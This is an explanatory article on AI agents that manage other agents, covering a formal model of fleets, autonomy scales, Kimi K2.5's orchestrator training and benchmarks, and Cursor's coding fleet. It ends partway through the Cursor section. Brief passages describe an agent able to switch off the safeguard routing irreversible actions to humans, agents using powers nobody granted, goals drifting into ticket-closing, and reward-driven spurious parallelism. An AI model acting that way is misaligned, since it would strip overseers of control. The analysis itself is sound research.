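# System-level autonomy: AI agents that manage other agents, allocate resources and change the systems they run

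## What system-level autonomy is and how it differs from doing a task

System-level autonomy is the degree to which an AI runs a system of AI agents without a person deciding each change to that system. Most agents act on a task, such as answering a customer, fixing a bug or booking a flight. Some also act on the group of agents doing the task. They start new agents and shut others down, decide which agents can exchange messages, rewrite the rules for assigning and checking work, and divide computing power and money among the parts of the system. The term is not settled. Engineers more often use "orchestration", and many writers include all of this under "autonomy", which usually means how much an agent can do without anyone stepping in.

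### Agents, harnesses and tokens

"Agent" has no agreed definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Here, "agent" just means a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take an action, get the result and choose the next action. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as plan, act, observe, repeat. They consider a system without this loop to be a prompt or a fixed workflow rather than an agent.

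A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, works in a loop: it reads the model's output, carries out any tool call (such as looking up an account or sending an email), and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The harness also enforces limits, for instance by pausing for a person's approval before a payment. Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and tokens are the usual measure of how much computing an agent uses. An agent that reads a customer's whole history before answering uses more tokens than one that reads only the last message.

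Agents running together make up a fleet. Many fleets have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, creates or assigns other agents and combines their results. The agents under it are its subagents. Typically, the orchestrator receives a broad objective and gives smaller goals to specialised agents, as *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes for supply chains. Such fleets were still rare in ordinary business in mid-2026. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding tools already start agents to work on parts of a job in parallel.

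### The parts of an agent system

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, wanted to compare different team structures under equal conditions, and for that they needed an exact description of a fleet. They write it as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the communication structure and Ω (omega) the orchestration policy.

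Each agent in A has a reasoning policy (in practice a language model), a set of tool actions open to it, a memory, and a decision function π that turns its history into a next action. One turn of the loop looks like this:

αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

The agent chooses an action α based on its history h, the environment returns an observation o, and the pair is added to the end of the history before the next turn.

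C lists who can pass information to whom. In an independent structure, every agent reports to a single collecting point and has no links to other agents. In a centralised structure, all links run through an orchestrator. A decentralised structure links every agent with every other, and a hybrid one has an orchestrator plus some direct links between peers. The choice matters more as a fleet grows, because 20 agents in a fully decentralised structure have 20 × 19 = 380 one-way links between them, and 30 agents have 870.

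Ω covers what happens over those links, including how the agents' outputs are combined into one result (by vote or synthesis, for example), whether the orchestrator can overrule a subagent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops. Two fleets with identical links can follow quite different rules. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is steering what agents do.

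Their description has no term for resources, and for a good reason: they held computing equal across all the structures so that only the structure could explain a difference in results. Outside an experiment somebody has to decide how much each part of a fleet may spend. So the description needs a fifth part, a budget B, which Kim and colleagues do not have. It covers the tokens, machine time, money and hours allotted to each part of the system:

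S = (A, E, C, Ω, B)

With this in hand the distinction is short. A task-level action changes E and leaves the other parts as they were. A system-level action changes A, C, Ω or B. Each of those four parts corresponds to a power that an AI may or may not hold:

- Staffing (A): creating, configuring and retiring agents.
- Communication (C): deciding who can talk to whom.
- Rules (Ω): deciding how the system assigns and checks work.
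- Resources (B): dividing computing, tokens, time and money.

System-level autonomy, stated exactly, is the degree to which an AI uses these four powers without a person deciding each use.

The boundary between doing a task and changing the system is not perfectly sharp. Every action adds to an agent's history and uses some tokens, so strictly speaking every action changes A and B, but only a change to an agent's configuration or to an allotment counts as system-level. Likewise, an orchestrator that passes a job to agent 7 under the existing rules is applying Ω, and it changes Ω only when it alters how later jobs are assigned. Shared files are harder to classify. Agents often influence each other by reading and writing the same documents, and an agent could add a line to a shared instruction file saying that small refunds need no check. That edit is formally a change to E, but if other agents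 then follow the line, it has changed Ω. It therefore makes more sense to classify the edit by its effect on later work than by where the text is stored.

### A support desk whose backlog doubles

Imagine a software company whose customer support runs on 20 agents. One agent, the orchestrator, manages the others. Ten handle general questions, six handle technical ones and three handle refunds. After a faulty update, the backlog grows from 600 open tickets to 1,200, and most of the new tickets are technical.

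One of the refund agents picks up a ticket from a customer who paid twice. It finds the duplicate $30 charge, refunds it, writes to the customer and closes the ticket. This changes the environment, because the customer has $30 more and the backlog is down to 1,199, but there are still 20 agents with the same links, rules and allotments. The action is therefore task-level, regardless of how well the agent did it or how little anyone supervised it.

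The manager agent responds to the same backlog by creating ten agents, nine for technical questions and one to check refunds. It places the checker between the refund agents and the payment system. It moves 8 million tokens a day from the general queue to the technical queue. It also changes the escalation rule so that an unsolved ticket reaches a human employee after 48 hours instead of 24.

| Part of the system | Before | After |
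| --- | --- | --- |
| A (agents) | 20: 1 manager, 10 general, 6 technical, 3 refunds | 30: 1 manager, 10 general, 15 technical, 3 refunds, 1 checker |
| C (communication) | Manager linked to 19 agents | Manager linked to 29 agents; each refund agent also linked to the checker |
| Ω (rules) | Refund agents pay directly; unsolved tickets go to a person after 24 hours | Checker must agree before any payment; unsolved tickets go to a person after 48 hours |
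| B (tokens per day) | 40 million: general 20, technical 12, refunds 6, manager 2 | 40 million: general 12, technical 20, refunds 5, checker 1, manager 2 |
| E (environment) | 1,200 open tickets | 1,200 open tickets |

The bottom row is the odd one. The manager has used all four powers and not one customer has an answer yet.

The table also shows that the powers depend on each other. Adding the checker took a new agent, three new links, a new rule and a million tokens. Because the total budget stayed at 40 million tokens, adding ten agents left less for each. A general agent's daily budget fell 40 percent, from 2 million tokens to 1.2 million, so it might stop reading old correspondence before it replies. We don't know whether the larger fleet does better until someone measures it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams performed between 80.8 percent better and 70 percent worse than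 a single agent, depending on the task.

### Proposing a change, making it, and moving the limits

"The manager agent controls staffing" could mean that the manager requests ten more agents and the head of support says yes or no. It could also mean that the manager adds the ten itself, under a cap set by the head of support, or that it is free to raise the cap. An AI's outer limits are the bounds within which it may use its powers, and changing them is a power in addition to the other four.

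| Power | Proposes a change | Makes it within outer limits | Changes the outer limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staffing | Asks for ten more agents | Adds ten, under a cap of 40 agents | Raises the cap to 80 |
| Communication | Suggests linking refund agents to a checker | Opens any link inside the support fleet | Lets support agents message the engineering department's agents |
| Rules | Drafts the 48-hour escalation rule | Sets any escalation time up to 72 hours | Removes the 72-hour ceiling |
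| Resources | Recommends moving 8 million tokens | Moves tokens between queues, under 40 million a day in total | Raises the daily total |

An AI can belong in different columns for different powers. For example, a cautious company might let the manager AI reallocate tokens freely but still insist on reading every new rule.

Versions of the two left-hand columns already exist. The mine-dispatch system in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) has three settings, adjustable for each agent and each kind of situation. An agent can suggest an action and leave the decision to the dispatcher, act once the dispatcher approves, or act by itself within a set of reversible actions that people have authorised beforehand. The first two settings both amount to proposing, because a person decides each case. No setting lets an agent move the limits, but the design shows why that ability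 deserves its own column. In the current prototype, the autonomy configuration sends dangerous or irreversible actions to a human, so an agent with access to the configuration could switch that safeguard off. Similarly, the support desk's cap of 40 agents restrains the manager only as long as someone else controls the cap.

All of this concerns permission, which is separate from whether an agent is able to use a power. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a framework on this distinction. An agent may also use a power that nobody granted it.

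### Why system-level mistakes are a different kind of mistake

If a technical agent tells a customer to reinstall a program that only needed a restart, one customer loses an hour. Now suppose the 48-hour escalation rule is wrong, because a business whose system is down cannot wait two days for a human. That error affects every urgent ticket from now on.

Copying makes the problem worse because the nine new technical agents come from one specification, so an outdated instruction in it gives all nine the same fault. Reid and colleagues note that a workforce of independently minded employees has no equivalent of this. They also report a study by Barrak of a small pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. This evidence is indirect,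 since a plan for one task is not a change to the system, but the new technical agents are in much the same position as the executor because they work from what the manager gives them.

The damage also comes late. On the day the manager changes the escalation rule, the figures look better because fewer tickets go to people. A customer whom the old rule would have passed to a person on Tuesday now waits until Wednesday, and perhaps cancels the following month. Researchers who study failures inside a single run already face a similar gap. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the step at which a failure becomes visible from the decisive step that caused it. It finds the decisive step with a counterfactual test, which a step passes if the failure goes away when its action is corrected and the rest of the run unfolds from there.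 More than one step may pass.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that even within one log, language models struggle to pick out the root cause because the logs are long and full of redundant material. A system-level cause is harder to find because it may not be in that log. The record of the lost customer's ticket shows a technical agent working as well as it could for two days. The decisive step is in the manager's record from a week earlier, so a method that searches only the ticket will attribute the failure to the technical agent. The manager also made four changes at once, and any one or any combination of them could explain a drop in customer satisfaction. That makes 15 possible causes, not counting the faulty update that started it all.

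Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) raise a longer-term worry in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. An agent that only chooses how to reach a given goal has limited autonomy. But when one agent sets the goal for another, they argue, the pair has some freedom over goals that neither has alone, and the human's original instruction constrains each intermediate goal less as the chain gets longer. On the support desk, "help our customers faster" could become "reduce the technical backlog" for the manager and then "close tickets" for a technical agent, which could easily close tickets without helping anybody. The argument is structural and not based on measurements, and how fast the constraint weakens in practice is unknown.

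A mistake in a single task can be more serious than a system-level one. The head of support can restore the 24-hour rule in a minute, whereas a refund paid to a fraudster can't be recovered. But someone first has to suspect that changing the rule caused a problem, and restoring it doesn't fix the tickets that were already mishandled because of the change.

### What the usual scales of autonomy measure

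The best-known way to grade an agent's autonomy is by the role left to its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels on this basis. It illustrates them with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same throughout, and a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

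1. Operator. The user plans and drives the work. The agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting search terms or summarising a report that the user has opened.
2. Collaborator. User and agent draw up the plan together and split the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any point.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and works for long stretches and comes back for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over directly.
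4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it cannot get further alone, as when it needs a password or a signature on a consequential step.
5. Observer. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The scale is useful, and its central claim is sound: how much an agent consults people is a design choice, and even a very capable agent can be given a low level of autonomy. But the scale measures something different from system-level autonomy. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to carry out intentions. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator, and which does sums in the background all day without supervision, has high autonomy and little agency. It also has no system-level power. A technical agent on the support desk that closes tickets all night while its user only observes is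 at level 5, but it has no system-level power either, because it cannot add another agent or change a rule.

The manager agent can easily rank lower in autonomy. If it drafts its plan for thirty agents, asks the head of support which queue matters most and waits for a signature, it belongs at level 3 or 4, even though its plan affects all four parts of the system. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve without reading. If the head of support signs everything unread, the manager agent in practice makes the changes itself.

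The "user" in this scheme is whoever issues the request, which may be another AI. A technical agent that consults the manager agent at every step would rank low on the scale even if no human had looked at the support desk for a month. Each agent's individual level therefore does not measure how much control people have over the fleet.

Other scales have a similar focus. The scale in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) runs from agents that only observe, through agents that draft or prepare actions for a human, to agents that carry out high-impact work. It accounts for an action's risk and reversibility, but not for whether the action affects the work or the system. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, comes closer to this distinction by using two axes instead of one. The first measures how independently a single agent works, and the second covers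 how many agents run and who coordinates them. At the far end, a manager agent starts when a new issue arrives, assigns workers, checks their output, retries what failed and calls a person only for exceptions. That manager has a share of the staffing power. Yet Osmani leaves the design of the operating rules to people, so a fleet of a thousand agents could rank at the top of both axes while Ω remains entirely under human control.

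### Autonomic computing

Software that manages other software is much older than language models. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. It proposed a remedy called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) laid out the design. Each element of the system pairs a resource, such as a database or a server, with an autonomic manager, a program that runs in a continuous loop, monitoring the resource, analysing the readings, planning a change and executing it.

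The manager's policies set its aims. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (White, Hanson and colleagues, 2004), also from IBM, gives an example of the simplest type of policy, which is to increase the share of processor time by 5 percent if response time exceeds 2 seconds. Following this rule changes B and requires no language model. A goal policy states only the target (response time must not exceed 2 seconds) and leaves the program to work out how to meet it. A utility function ranks the possible states of the system, so the program also works out which target is worth pursuing. The architecture also allowed managers to have different degrees of authority. One might only be able to give an element new monitoring policies, while another could replace any of the element's policies.

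Programs could thus set policies for other programs, but people set the top-level goals and constraints. Kephart and Chess expected automation to arrive in stages: it would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and eventually, as trust grew, make and act on lower-level decisions. The last two stages correspond to proposing a change and making one within limits. Kephart and Chess did not plan for a stage in which the system would write its own highest-level goals, and they were concerned even about people writing them. They thought such systems would reduce human error in general but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in specifying the goals, and that it would be very difficult to trace a bad policy through its indirect effects.

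IBM's rule about processor time could only do what its author wrote down. A language model that manages other agents can come up with a 48-hour escalation rule that nobody had listed as an option, and send it in plain English to 29 other agents.

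## Kimi K2.5: a model trained to create and schedule its own subagents

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a language model that had learned to do part of the job of the hypothetical manager agent in the support desk example. The model is open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run it. In a mode called Agent Swarm, it breaks a large task into pieces, creates subagents for them and runs the subagents at the same time. When asked for the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches, it created 100 subagents to research them in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* (2026).

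Developers can get similar behaviour from an ordinary model by writing a prompt about when to delegate. Moonshot instead trained Kimi K2.5 to decide whether to split a job, when, and into what. Zhang (2026) collected 84 works on training agent teams for *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer coding tools that run agents in parallel, but as of May 2026 neither had disclosed whether it trains its models to coordinate.

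### Creating a subagent as an action

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes two tools that the orchestrator uses to manage subagents. The orchestrator calls them in the same way as its tools for searching the web, browsing and running code. One, create_subagent, takes a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that define an agent's role. The other, assign_task, takes the agent's name and a description of the work. The harness then launches the agent, which works alone and sends back a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator can launch many agents at once and reuse an agent configuration for a later task.

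In one demonstration, a user gave K2.5 a complete playthrough of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, 24 hours of footage in 32 files, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator listed the files, created 32 subagents with one video each, and told each where to save its notes. After reading the notes, it created nine more subagents to cut clips of the best fights. Nobody had specified how many subagents to create, but a written rule prompted the first batch. In its written reasoning beforehand, the orchestrator cited an instruction file under which videos of 25 megabytes or more should go to parallel subagents. The second batch seems to have been the model's own idea.

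### Why only the orchestrator learns

Moonshot trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Moonshot calls its version parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL).

Training the orchestrator and the subagents together on a shared reward can reinforce bad work and discourage good work, because the final score does not show how well each subagent did. Suppose ten subagents research a table and one of them returns nonsense, which the orchestrator ignores. The finished table is correct, so the shared reward would reinforce the nonsense. If all ten subagents did flawless work but the orchestrator merged it badly, the low score would discourage all ten.

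The Kimi Team therefore froze the subagents. They run on a fixed copy of the model, saved partway through training, and only the orchestrator's parameters change. A subagent's reply is treated like a search result, as something the orchestrator observes and must respond to, not as output to improve. This also makes training more stable, because the subagents' abilities don't keep changing while the orchestrator learns to manage them. To save compute, the team began with small models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

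Because the subagents are frozen, they never learn to write the kind of report that this orchestrator can use best, and only the orchestrator can adapt. The Kimi Team do not discuss this drawback.

### Paying for parallel work, and then ceasing to pay

The reward for an attempt y at a task x has three terms:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, scores the result itself and is the only one Moonshot ultimately cares about. Used alone, however, it tends to produce an orchestrator that never delegates. Early in training the model splits work badly, so attempts with subagents often score worse than attempts without them. Training then favours working alone, and the model never gets the practice it would need to benefit from delegating. The Kimi Team call this serial collapse. The first term, r_parallel, counteracts it by rewarding the creation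 of subagents.

A reward for creating subagents can lead the orchestrator to create many of them for no reason, which the Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. The middle term, r_finish, rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete, so the orchestrator gains less by assigning vague or impossible ones. This is only a partial defence, because a subagent given a trivial task, such as reporting today's date, will always complete it but contribute nothing.

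Partly for this reason, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over the course of training. The Kimi Team do not give their starting values, so the values in this example are invented, and it ignores r_finish. If λ₁ is 0.3, a single agent that answers a question perfectly scores 1. Ten subagents that give a slightly worse answer earn 0.9 for the result and 0.3 for the parallelism, or 1.2 altogether, so training favors the worse answer. At λ₁ = 0.05, the ten subagents earn only 0.95, and the single agent scores higher. The two extra terms are there to get the model to try delegation at all, and once it has become reasonably good at it, the reward can depend on r_perf alone.

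The training tasks also encouraged delegation. The Kimi Team wrote prompts that required searching many sources at once, following several lines of reasoning, reading long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts did not mention working in parallel, but an agent working alone would often hit its step limit before finishing. During training, accuracy and the average number of parallel agents rose together. This is expected on tasks chosen to favour delegation, and it doesn't show whether the model also learned when not to divide a task.

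### Critical steps

An orchestrator that splits work well should finish sooner, so Moonshot needed a measure of time that does not depend on how fast the machines happen to be. It counts critical steps. A run consists of stages t = 1, …, T. In each stage the main agent acts, usually in one step, and may launch a group of subagents, and the stage lasts until the slowest of them is done:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

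Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i.

A single agent needs 200 steps to read 40 web pages at 5 steps each. If the orchestrator instead gives ten subagents 4 pages each, the job takes 22 critical steps: 1 to launch the subagents, 20 for them to read in parallel, and 1 to write up the answer. If it divides the pages unevenly, giving one subagent 13 pages and the other nine 3 each, the nine finish after 15 steps, but the orchestrator has to wait 65 steps for the last one, which brings the total to 67.

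| Arrangement | Steps by all agents | Critical steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent reads 40 pages | 200 | 200 |
| Ten subagents, 4 pages each | 202 | 22 |
| Ten subagents, one with 13 pages and nine with 3 | 202 | 67 |
| Ten subagents with 4 pages each, plus ten that each reread one page | 252 | 22 |

The Kimi Team limited critical steps instead of total steps in both training and evaluation, which gave the orchestrator an incentive to divide work evenly. Merely adding agents doesn't help it stay within the limit. But critical steps measure waiting time, not total work, so they can miss redundant work. In the last row of the table, the ten redundant subagents increase the work by a quarter while the critical steps stay at 22.

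An orchestrator can also be trained to limit cost. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, ParaManager, with a reward for efficiency as well as accuracy, correct format and diversity, which covers parallel calls and the variety of tools. An attempt gets the full efficiency reward up to a target cost, then progressively less, and none at twice the target. Under this reward, the ten rereading subagents could lower the score. ParaManager works on a much smaller scale than Kimi, with at most four parallel calls in each of 12 rounds.

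### What the fleet gained

At its release, K2.5 could run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps on a single job and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*. The speed figure comes from WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect many facts from the web into a table. As the Kimi Team raised the target score from 30 to 70 percent, the time a single agent needed roughly quadrupled, while the time needed with subagents rose much less.

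The fleet also produced better results than a single K2.5 agent. Its item-level F1 score on WideSearch, which combines the share of entries that are correct with the share of required entries found, was 79.0 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for the single agent. On Moonshot's own benchmark of very large jobs, such as reading over a hundred documents or writing more than 100,000 words, the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3. That gain is less surprising because Moonshot designed the tasks to reward splitting the work.

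The most striking improvement, on BrowseComp, is partly an artefact of how the single agent was tested. The benchmark tests whether an agent can track down obscure facts. A single agent scored 60.6 percent and the fleet 78.4, but the single agent failed automatically on any question where its history outgrew the amount of text the model can take in at once. When the Kimi Team let it discard the history and carry on, it scored 74.9, so most of the 17.8-point gain was available without subagents. The fleet avoids the limit because each subagent keeps its own notes and passes only its conclusions to the orchestrator, which added another 3.5 points.

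Unlike the experiments by Kim and colleagues, none of these comparisons holds the amount of computing equal. On BrowseComp, each new subagent could take up to 100 steps of its own. Moonshot AI warns on its help page, *Agent Swarm*, that fleet jobs use significantly more credits than standard agent jobs.

In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The K2.6 orchestrator also detects when an agent fails or stalls, then reassigns the task or divides it differently. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports that the fleet's BrowseComp score rose to 86.3 percent. A single K2.6 agent scored 83.2 on BrowseComp and 80.8 on WideSearch, higher than a fleet of K2.5 agents on both. Some of the improvement may come from better handling of long histories. Moonshot did not disclose how it had changed the training.

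Agent Swarm later moved to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, and kept its limit of 300 subagents. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covered the release of its weights in early November. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that K3.1 Pro scores 92.1 percent on BrowseComp.

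Moonshot's help page also returns to the YouTube example, showing Agent Swarm using 300 subagents to find the top three creators in 100 niches, a job for which K2.5 had used 100. In both cases, the number of subagents equaled the limit at the time. It is unclear how many the orchestrator would create for this job if the limit were 1,000.

### SwarmBench

Moonshot tested K2.5 with its own subagents in its own harness. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, published in August, put ten models in charge of the same pool of subagents. In their harness the orchestrator creates an agent with a "spawn" action, which specifies four things:

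φ = (r, m, τ, c)

These are the agent's role r, the model m that runs it, the tools τ it may use, and its local context c, meaning the subtask and any background the orchestrator passes on. An orchestrator investigating a server failure might create a log analyst, run it on a cheap model, allow it only to read logs, and tell it the hour when the failure began.

The benchmark has 400 samples across eight tasks. Three tasks mainly test splitting up work (batch downloads, questions over many long documents, and hard mathematics). Three test delegation (reviewing a paper from several perspectives, finding the root cause of a system failure, and a treasure hunt on an unknown map that needs agents in two different roles). The other two, writing a long survey and filling in a table from web searches, test whether the orchestrator can combine the subagents' results. Gao and colleagues barred the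 orchestrator from using tools or answering by itself and hid part of the task from it, so it had to rely on subagents.

The table gives four of the eight tasks and the average over all eight.

| Model | Batch download | Root cause | Treasure hunt | Wide search | Average of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, orchestrating | 87.84 | 10.00 | 10.33 | 38.67 | 50.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, orchestrating | 61.50 | 5.50 | 2.38 | 31.67 | 43.51 |
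| Claude Haiku 4.5, orchestrating | 34.30 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 19.05 | 33.05 |
| Kimi K2.5, orchestrating | 36.48 | 8.82 | 8.33 | 12.05 | 32.81 |
| GPT-5-mini, alone | 45.66 | 1.02 | 2.13 | 6.32 | 24.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, alone | 40.11 | 3.19 | 0.50 | 7.01 | 23.76 |

Kimi K2.5 came ninth of ten, an odd result for the only model in the group with a published record of training as an orchestrator. It finished second to GPT-5.4 on two of the delegation tasks, root causes and the treasure hunt. But it did poorly on batch downloads and wide search, the kinds of task Moonshot had trained it on. One possible reason is that it had learned to manage copies of itself while using its own tools, and it had neither in this experiment. The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from the simpler one that K2.5 is a weaker model than GPT-5.4.

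K2.5 also kept more subagents running at once than any other model, yet it saved less time than Gemini 3 Flash, which ran fewer. Some of the habit that r_parallel rewarded may have persisted after the reward ended. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the work was structured, since running many agents saves little time if they repeat each other's work or wait for one another.

The single-agent baselines in the table are all models from the subagent pool, which are weaker than most of the orchestrators, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show that orchestration doubled the score. GPT-5.4 as an orchestrator scored 26 points higher than GPT-5-mini alone, but we don't know what GPT-5.4 would have scored alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model tested both ways. It scored about 9 points higher overall as an orchestrator, but a few points lower on batch downloads. Some of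 the overall gain may have come from the other models in the pool, because Haiku could hand work to them when orchestrating.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade the orchestrators' conduct. The orchestrators scored lowest on combining results, below splitting up work and delegating it, and the weaker models struggled most with this step. Gao's team could improve performance on several tasks without any training by extracting lessons from past runs, including notes on each subagent model's strengths, and adding them to the orchestrator's context. The ranking is already dated because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have appeared since these ten models, and SwarmBench provides little evidence of how well the newer models would run a fleet.

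### Was it right to create that agent?

Because the subagents are frozen, only the orchestrator is trained on the result of a run. A harder problem is working out which of its decisions led to that result, since it may make a hundred decisions in a run and receive one score at the end.

Moonshot's training method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the average. If four of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.5 and each successful attempt is 0.5 above it. Training then makes everything the orchestrator wrote in those four attempts somewhat more likely, with a cap on how far any token's probability can shift. A tool call that created a useless subagent in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the one that created the subagent that found the answer, which Zhang calls credit diffusion.

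With enough attempts some of the error averages out, because useless subagents also turn up in failed runs. But averaging only works if there is something to compare. What the orchestrator needs to learn is the difference between two expected scores from the same point in a job:

value of creating the agent = E[r | it creates the agent] − E[r | it does not]

Each run shows the outcome either with the subagent or without it. If the orchestrator always creates a fact checker, no run shows what would happen without one, so the scores can't reveal whether the fact checker is essential or a waste of money. Zhang organises the survey around two observations, one of which is that spawn decisions are non-identifiable, meaning that outcomes alone don't determine their value. Even with some runs of both kinds, a subagent's value depends on how well the orchestrator briefed it, what the other subagents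 were doing, and whether anyone used its answer.

To test whether an agent contributed, one could go back to the moment it was created, leave it out, and rerun the rest of the job. Testing each agent in a fleet of 100 once would take at least 100 extra runs, and finding out whether two agents were duplicating each other would take more. Running the agents already takes up most of the time in this sort of training, according to Zhang. K2.5's reward doesn't measure each agent's contribution. While λ₁ is above zero, it rewards the orchestrator for creating agents in general, and after that it depends on the overall score.

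Creating agents is also only one of the five decisions Zhang distinguishes, along with whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. K2.5's reward has no separate term for combining results, and none of the works Zhang collected up to May 2026 had an explicit method for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop. ParaManager can end a run by choosing to give its final answer, but its reward influences when it does so only indirectly, by penalizing length and cost.

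### What the orchestrator controls

Moonshot AI's publicity piece *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* describes an organisation with bosses, employees and divisions of labour that "isn't designed by humans. It designs itself." K2.5's published set-up supports this claim for one of the four system-level powers and only partly for the other three.

| Power | What the K2.5 orchestrator decides | What its designers fixed |
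| --- | --- | --- |
| Staffing | How many subagents to create, when, and with what instructions | The maximum number, and the model and tools behind each one |
| Communication | What to tell each subagent | Each subagent reports to the orchestrator in a single message and has no direct link to the others |
| Rules | How to divide the current job, whether to have anything checked, how to combine the results | The reward that shaped these choices, and how the harness launches agents and returns their results |
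| Resources | How many subagents' worth of steps to use | The number of steps for each agent |

The orchestrator's real change to the system is in staffing. No person approves each new agent, so within its limits the orchestrator can add agents itself instead of only proposing them. It has less control than the orchestrator in SwarmBench, which also picks each agent's model and tools, but more than the one in *MS-Eval* (October 2026), a benchmark in which the orchestrator chooses from a short list of ready-made types, such as a coder, an explorer and a planner.

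The orchestrator gets more resources by creating subagents. It can't move steps from one subagent to another or ask for a higher step limit. In the BrowseComp tests, it had 15 steps for itself and 100 for each subagent, so each new subagent allowed up to 100 more steps on a question. A designer who wanted to limit the orchestrator's total resource use would have to limit which subagents it can create, or how many.

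Kimi K2.5 can set rules only for the current job. It can decide to have a fact checker review a table, for example, but it has no tool for making that a standing policy, and its default behavior changes only when Moonshot retrains it.

In Claw Groups, a preview feature of K2.6, users bring their own agents, which can run any model on any device, and people can also join as members. K2.6 matches tasks to members and reassigns tasks that get stuck. Moonshot no longer determines which models and tools the agents have, and K2.6 has to work with members it did not choose.

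## Cursor's coding fleet: from equal agents to planners and workers

While Moonshot trained a model to run a fleet, Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, used models that other companies had trained and changed how the fleet was organized. It tried several structures before hundreds of agents could work on one program at once, and its engineer Wilson Lin described the failures in unusual detail. Lin published the first results in January 2026 and longer accounts in February and July. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports.

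The main test project was a web browser called FastRender. Lin started with a single agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it to plan and then build a browser engine. The agent lost track of the plan and kept announcing that it had finished. Next, Lin had it map out the major pieces of work and started agents on them by hand. In the February account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin says this produced more code but not a much better browser, because the agents could not communicate.

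### Equal agents and one shared file

The agents in the first self-organising fleet had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, according to Lin's January account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status. The file had a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. An agent had to acquire the lock before changing the file, and the others had to wait until it released the lock.

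That only works if agents hold the lock briefly, and these held it for too long or never released it. Suppose an agent spends 6 minutes on a task, then holds the lock for 4 minutes while it reads the file, decides what to do next and records its choice. Alone, it finishes 6 tasks an hour, so 20 agents should finish 120. But at 4 minutes per claim, the fleet can claim only 15 tasks an hour, which is the work of two and a half agents. These numbers are invented, but Lin saw a similar slowdown, with 20 agents working at the pace of two or three. To keep all 20 busy in this example, each would have to release the lock within about 19 seconds.

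The agents also made mistakes with the lock. Some crashed while holding it, some tried to acquire it when they already had it, and some changed the file without acquiring it. More detailed prompts didn't help.

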